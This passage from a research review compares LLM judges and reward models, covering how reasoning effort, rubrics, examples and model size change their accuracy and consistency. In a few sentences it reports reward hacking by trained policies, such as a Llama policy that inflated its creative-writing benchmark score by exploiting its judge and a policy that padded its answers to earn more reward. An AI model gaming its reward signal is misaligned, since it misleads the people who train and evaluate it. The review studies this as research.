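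More reasoning effort also helped. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning. They learned from different traces, so the longer traces may have helped by giving the judge more of the reference judge's reasoning to copy, as well as by letting it reason at greater length.

Rubrics did not make up for a 14B judge's lack of reasoning. The reference judge wrote specific criteria for each instruction, and the 14B judge used them both in training and when scoring the policies. This raised its agreement with the reference judge above that of the best reasoning judge, but the policies trained on its verdicts still fell in the reference judge's ratings.

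### Choosing a judge to train with

A judge that reasons can still be a poor source of rewards for training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialised reasoning judge. The two judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. However, Qwen3-8B kept improving when trained with rewards from Qwen3-14B but collapsed when trained with rewards from RRM-32B.

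On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B gave unsound reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts, and RRM-32B did so for 59%. Further training on verdicts alone raised Qwen3-14B's share to 47% but hardly changed Qwen3-8B's. Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference reasons and checked the judges against them, so the measure may favour judges whose reasons resemble its own. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B also differ in size and training, so the quality of their reasons may not have caused the collapse.

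In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a policy trained with the judge that was rewarded for its reasons scored 69.1% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative writing section, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. The gain is encouraging, but the benchmark alone cannot confirm that the writing improved, because the Llama policy scored about 90% on the same section by exploiting its judge.

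Larger judges may be harder to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7B reward model tended to earn more reward by writing longer answers, while the answers of one trained with a 72B reward model stayed much more stable in length. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, policies also took longer to exploit the larger non-reasoning judges, but the largest of these had only 14B parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not always produce a better policy.

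Part of the problem is that ordinary accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors hardly affect training or even help it. For example, a judge does little harm by misranking two bad answers that the policy almost never writes. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually made accuracy a better predictor of the trained model's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

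## Which judges gain most from extra reasoning and examples

Extra reasoning and solved examples help weak judges most on easy comparisons and stronger judges most on hard ones, so the gap between weak and strong judges can narrow or widen. Jayarao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they tested three sizes of Qwen3 on the same RewardBench pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy in per cent with thinking off, then with seven solved examples in the prompt, then with thinking on.

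| Task | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 63.97, 68.16, 83.03 | 86.45, 89.25, 93.02 | 95.11, 94.27, 96.09 |
| Harder chat | 44.52, 48.36, 46.60 | 46.60, 52.08, 60.14 | 60.09, 69.41, 78.78 |
| Safety | 47.77, 57.97, 48.11 | 71.59, 79.80, 71.69 | 84.19, 91.69, 87.70 |
| Reasoning | 51.53, 50.96, 70.32 | 65.79, 66.09, 86.92 | 77.06, 79.15, 96.08 |

Thinking helped the smallest model most on ordinary chat and the largest most on harder chat. On ordinary chat, it added 19.1 points for the smallest model, 6.6 for the middle one and 1.0 for the largest, narrowing the gap between the smallest and largest from 31 points to 13. On harder chat, it added 2.1, 13.5 and 18.7 points respectively, widening that gap from 16 points to 32. Giving the models seven examples also helped larger models more on harder chat, but the gains varied less with size, at 3.8, 5.5 and 9.3 points.

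Averaging over the four tasks hides how the gains vary with a judge's size. Thinking added an average of 10.1, 10.3 and 10.5 points for the three sizes, and seven examples added 4.4, 4.2 and 4.5.

Gains in percentage points also understate how much a good judge improves, because it has fewer errors left to correct. On reasoning problems, thinking added about the same number of points at every model size (18.8, 21.1 and 19.0), but it removed 39% of the smallest model's errors, 62% of the middle one's and 83% of the largest one's. On harder chat, it removed 4%, 25% and 47%. Ordinary chat is still the exception, because the share of errors removed fell as size increased (53%, 48% and 20%). The 20% figure is based on few errors, since the scores are consistent with 716 verdicts, of which the largest model (4B) got 35 wrong without thinking and 28 with it.

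### A threshold and a ceiling

This pattern would arise if judges below some threshold could not use the method and judges near the accuracy ceiling had few errors left to fix. Jayarao and colleagues propose the threshold, noting that the 0.6B model does worse than guessing on harder chat. Position bias cannot explain a score below 50%, because the figures average over both answer orders. The model must have preferred the wrong answers or failed to give readable verdicts, and thinking barely changed that.

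Let $a$ be a judge's accuracy without the method, $c$ the share of its errors that the method corrects, and $h$ the share of its correct verdicts that the method spoils. Then

$$\text{gain} = c(1-a) - ha.$$

A judge below the threshold has a small $c$, and a judge near the ceiling has a small $1-a$. Three hypothetical judges show the effect:

| Judge | $a$ | $c$ | $h$ | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
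| Weak | 45% | 5% | 3% | 1.4 |
| Middling | 60% | 50% | 3% | 18.2 |
| Strong | 95% | 50% | 3% | −0.4 |

The method corrects half of the strong judge's errors and spoils 3% of its correct verdicts, the same rates as for the middling judge. The strong judge still loses accuracy because it makes so few errors that the spoiled verdicts outnumber the corrected ones. For a judge that is 95% accurate, a method must correct errors at 19 times the rate at which it spoils correct verdicts to break even.

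Neither limit is a fixed property of a model. The 0.6B model gained almost nothing on harder chat but 19 points on ordinary chat and on reasoning problems. The 4B model is the strongest judge in this study but tiny by 2026 standards, so its large gains on harder chat do not show that frontier models would gain even more.

The threshold also applies to outside help. When the prompt included a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy on reasoning problems rose by 8.6 points for both larger models and fell by 1.4 for the smallest. Seeing the reasoning behind an answer can even do harm. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, it led Qwen3-8B, but not GPT-4o, to accept nearly every answer. Simpler help can benefit the weaker judge more. For example, a warning about fake citations raised Gemma 4's accuracy by twice as many points as Claude Opus 4.6's.

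Thinking helped least on safety, where a rubric worked best for the two larger models. The rubric listed what makes a refusal correct and warned against refusing harmless requests. With it, accuracy reached 84.5% at 1.7B and 95.3% at 4B, compared with 71.7% and 87.7% with thinking. Whether a model should refuse a request depends partly on policy, and a judge cannot work out a policy it has not been given. Jayarao and colleagues write that the rubric was better at every size, but at 0.6B it lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%. Seven examples worked best at that size.

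### What the methods cost

The next table shows the 4B model's average gain over the four tasks and its computation relative to the same model without help.

| Method | Average gain in points | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Reference answer | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Rubric | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Seven examples | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Three examples | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Combining repeated verdicts | 0.9 | 3.0 |

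Examples require a lot of computation because the judge has to read all of them before every verdict. However, these figures count arithmetic operations, not money or time. Models usually take longer to write a token than to read one, providers charge more for written tokens, and a system can process the same seven examples once and reuse the result. Counting tokens instead makes thinking look much more demanding. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens with thinking on, depending on the dataset.

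Zhang and colleagues also found signs of the ceiling. They counted the pairs that a model judged correctly in only one of the two modes, thinking or non-thinking, because choosing the better mode can improve accuracy only on those pairs. The potential gain shrank as the models grew from 1.7B to 8B, because the larger models were already more accurate without thinking.

### Consistency without an explanation

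Jayarao and colleagues ran their bias tests only on the 4B model, so their results do not show whether thinking makes weak and strong judges more alike in bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the consistency of 13 judges using SAGE, a test that needs no known right answers. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders and may call a tie. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version.

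Let $y_{ij}$ be the verdict when answer $i$ comes first and answer $j$ second: 1 if the judge prefers $i$, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. The two measures are

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}], \qquad \text{order violation} = \min_{O}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{1}[y_{ij} \neq p_{ij}],$$

where $O$ is any ranking of the six answers, with ties allowed, and $p_{ij}$ is the verdict that the ranking implies. Instability is a flip rate that also counts a win in one order and a tie in the other. The order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders, these pairs add nothing to instability but two to the order violation.

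In practice, instability and order violation measure nearly the same thing. Each unstable pair requires at least one changed verdict, so the order violation is at least 15 times the instability. On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an instability of 0.250 and an order violation of 4.08. Unstable pairs account for at least 3.75 of that 4.08, so circular preferences add little.

The judges normally explained their reasoning before the verdict. In a second run, Feng and colleagues told them to output only the verdict. The table gives instability on the hard version.

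| Judge | With explanation | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.269 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.331 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.396 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.436 | 0.447 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.460 | 0.417 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.464 | 0.559 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
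| GPT-4o-mini | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.573 | 0.625 |

Without the explanation, the five most consistent judges in Feng and colleagues' table changed by less than 0.02. Of the other eight, four became clearly less consistent, three became more consistent and GPT-5-Chat hardly changed. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation while top models can do without it, and give Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3 as examples. But Qwen3-30B was the more consistent of the two when both gave explanations, and GPT-4o-mini, which is not a top model, also improved without one. Their conclusion would also be the reverse of the result on harder chat, where the strongest of the three Qwen3 models gained most from thinking.

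Even the stability of the top judges may have little to do with ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning-tuned, so they may still reason first when told to output only a verdict. Also, a judge that calls every pair a tie gets a perfect score of zero on both measures, so fewer contradictions when judges give no explanation could simply mean more ties.

On the easy version, removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent. Instability rose most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.221 to 0.364. A short explanation seems to help when there is a clear difference to find.

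Even the top judges still made errors on the hard version, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on a quarter of the pairs. Perhaps many of the answers were about equally good, so more reasoning could not reveal a better one. Human annotators gave conflicting verdicts on 33% of the hard pairs, although a different person judged each order, so that figure includes disagreement between people. The task, as well as the judge, can therefore limit consistency. Still, instability fell by 16% when a judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for all 15 pairs.

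Adding judges helped less. A panel of three strong models had 2% less instability on the hard version than its best member, and a panel of three weaker models had 4% less. Debates between copies of one model raised Qwen3-4B's instability from 0.386 to 0.651. They lowered Qwen3-30B's from 0.649 to 0.518, but a single explanation lowered it more, to 0.413.

### When the judge has the right answer

Quite small models can approach maximum accuracy as judges when they are given a reference answer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters check solutions from eight datasets, with the correct answer in the prompt. The judges either gave a quick verdict in at most ten tokens or reasoned first, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The accuracy of the Qwen3 judges, in per cent, was as follows.

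| Judge | Quick verdict | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.92 | 76.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.11 | 85.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56 | 87.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.96 | 87.43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51 | 87.93 |

The benefit of reasoning shrinks steadily as models get larger, then turns into a small loss. Each figure is based on 64,824 verdicts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Llama models show the same trend, gaining 22 points at 1B and 2 at 3B but losing 3 at 8B. Qwen2.5-7B is an exception, as it gains 9 points, more than the smaller Qwen2.5 models did.

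Some of the losses among the top judges may not be real mistakes. *SLMJury* counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, and its prompt for quick verdicts told the judge to look only at the final answer. A judge that reasons may reject a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty steps, and this rejection would count as an error.

Laddha and colleagues argue that whether a judge should reason before giving a verdict depends on the task, not on the judge's capability, because reasoning can help a judge on one task and hurt the same judge on another. They therefore reject a single threshold between judges that should answer quickly and judges that should reason. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's score by only 0.25 points overall but by 23 points on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. On mathematics, eight of the 13 judges that could answer either way did better with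 quick verdicts.

This is a good argument against a threshold set by model size alone, but not against the two limits. When a judge is given the answer, checking a mathematics solution mostly means comparing two numbers. The best judges got 92% to 97% right without reasoning, so they had little to gain from it on that task and more to gain on others. The steady decline across the Qwen3 models shows that capability still matters when the tasks stay the same.

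A judge can also have little room to improve in one format and a lot in another. Phi-4, a 14B model, was the best judge of correctness when the judges gave quick verdicts. But when they scored whole conversations, its scores had a correlation of 0.21 with those of two much larger models, compared with 0.57 for its reasoning-tuned version. When they scored summaries, Phi-4's correlation with human ratings was slightly higher than the reasoning-tuned version's, at 0.52 against 0.48.

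Reasoning affected robustness less predictably than it affected accuracy. Laddha and colleagues gave five judges six roles, such as a strict or a lenient marker, and measured the spread in accuracy across roles. Reasoning narrowed the spread for Llama 3.1 8B from 10.5 to 6.2 points but widened it for Phi-4-mini from 1.1 to 11.7 points.

### Where the threshold lies

How large a model must be before a method helps depends on the method and the generation of models. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models, mostly from 2024, with five kinds of prompt. The main task was to detect harmful or otherwise undesirable output. Models with at least 32 billion parameters did best with a chain-of-thought prompt, while most smaller ones did better with simpler instructions. The smaller models struggled partly with format.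 On one set of jailbreak attempts, models of up to 32B often gave readable verdicts only 74% to 85% of the time with the chain-of-thought prompt.

That threshold is far above 1.7B, the size at which Qwen3 already gained from thinking on harder chat. Training probably explains much of the difference, because Qwen3 learned to reason at length, whereas a prompt can only elicit skills a model already has. Size alone did not determine which older models benefited, since Qwen2.5 14B gained from chain of thought and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not.

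Self-review requires even more of a judge. When Biskupski and Kleber had six models review their own verdicts, performance fell for nearly all combinations of model and prompt. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B declined the most, while GPT-4o's F1 score fell by only 0.01.

Training a judge to reason may also help only above a certain model size. SAGE tested JudgeLRM, the Qwen2.5 judges that were trained to reason with a reward for matching GPT-4's scores. On SAGE's hard version, this training lowered the 7B model's instability from 0.815 to 0.643 but raised the 3B model's from 0.687 to 0.757. Feng and colleagues suspect the smaller model picked up flaws in the training data.

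More reasoning effort can also make small reasoning models less accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025), GPT-5's average error fell by 1.5 percentage points between low and high effort. The error of GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in the family, rose from 9.7 points at low effort to 14.4 at medium and 17.0 at high, while its cost rose sixfold. The gpt-oss models also got worse with more effort on this task.

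### Frontier judges

On other tasks, extra reasoning helps gpt-oss substantially. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b's agreement with reference pass/fail grades rose from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at the highest setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84% by default, and raising its reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof quadrupled the cost without changing its agreement.

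Ten of Gemini's 200 verdicts changed with the extra reasoning, but it disagreed with the reference grades on 32 proofs both before and after. It must therefore have corrected 5 of 32 errors (16%) and spoiled 5 of 168 correct verdicts (3%), which cancel out in the formula for the gain. Some or all of these changes may be random, but Gemini had stopped gaining even though many apparent errors remained.

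Examples and detailed instructions also add little when a judge already does a task well. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. On sentiment, agreement with human ratings was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, whether the prompt was minimal or contained examples and a detailed guide. On toxicity, where people agree less about the standard, the longest prompt raised agreement from 0.91 to 0.94. Examples can help even a very capable judge by showing it the standard these raters used.

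Extra reasoning effort can also make up for smaller size, though this doesn't mean that small judges gain more from it than large ones. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest, as judges of agents that operate a computer. Terra at maximum effort slightly outperformed Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less, while Luna at maximum effort roughly matched Terra at low effort for a sixth of the price. Larger models were generally better, but the gains from size levelled off. More effort usually helped, though no reasoning was sometimes better than a little. At higher effort, Sol and Terra became worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, apparently because they overestimated what could be done.
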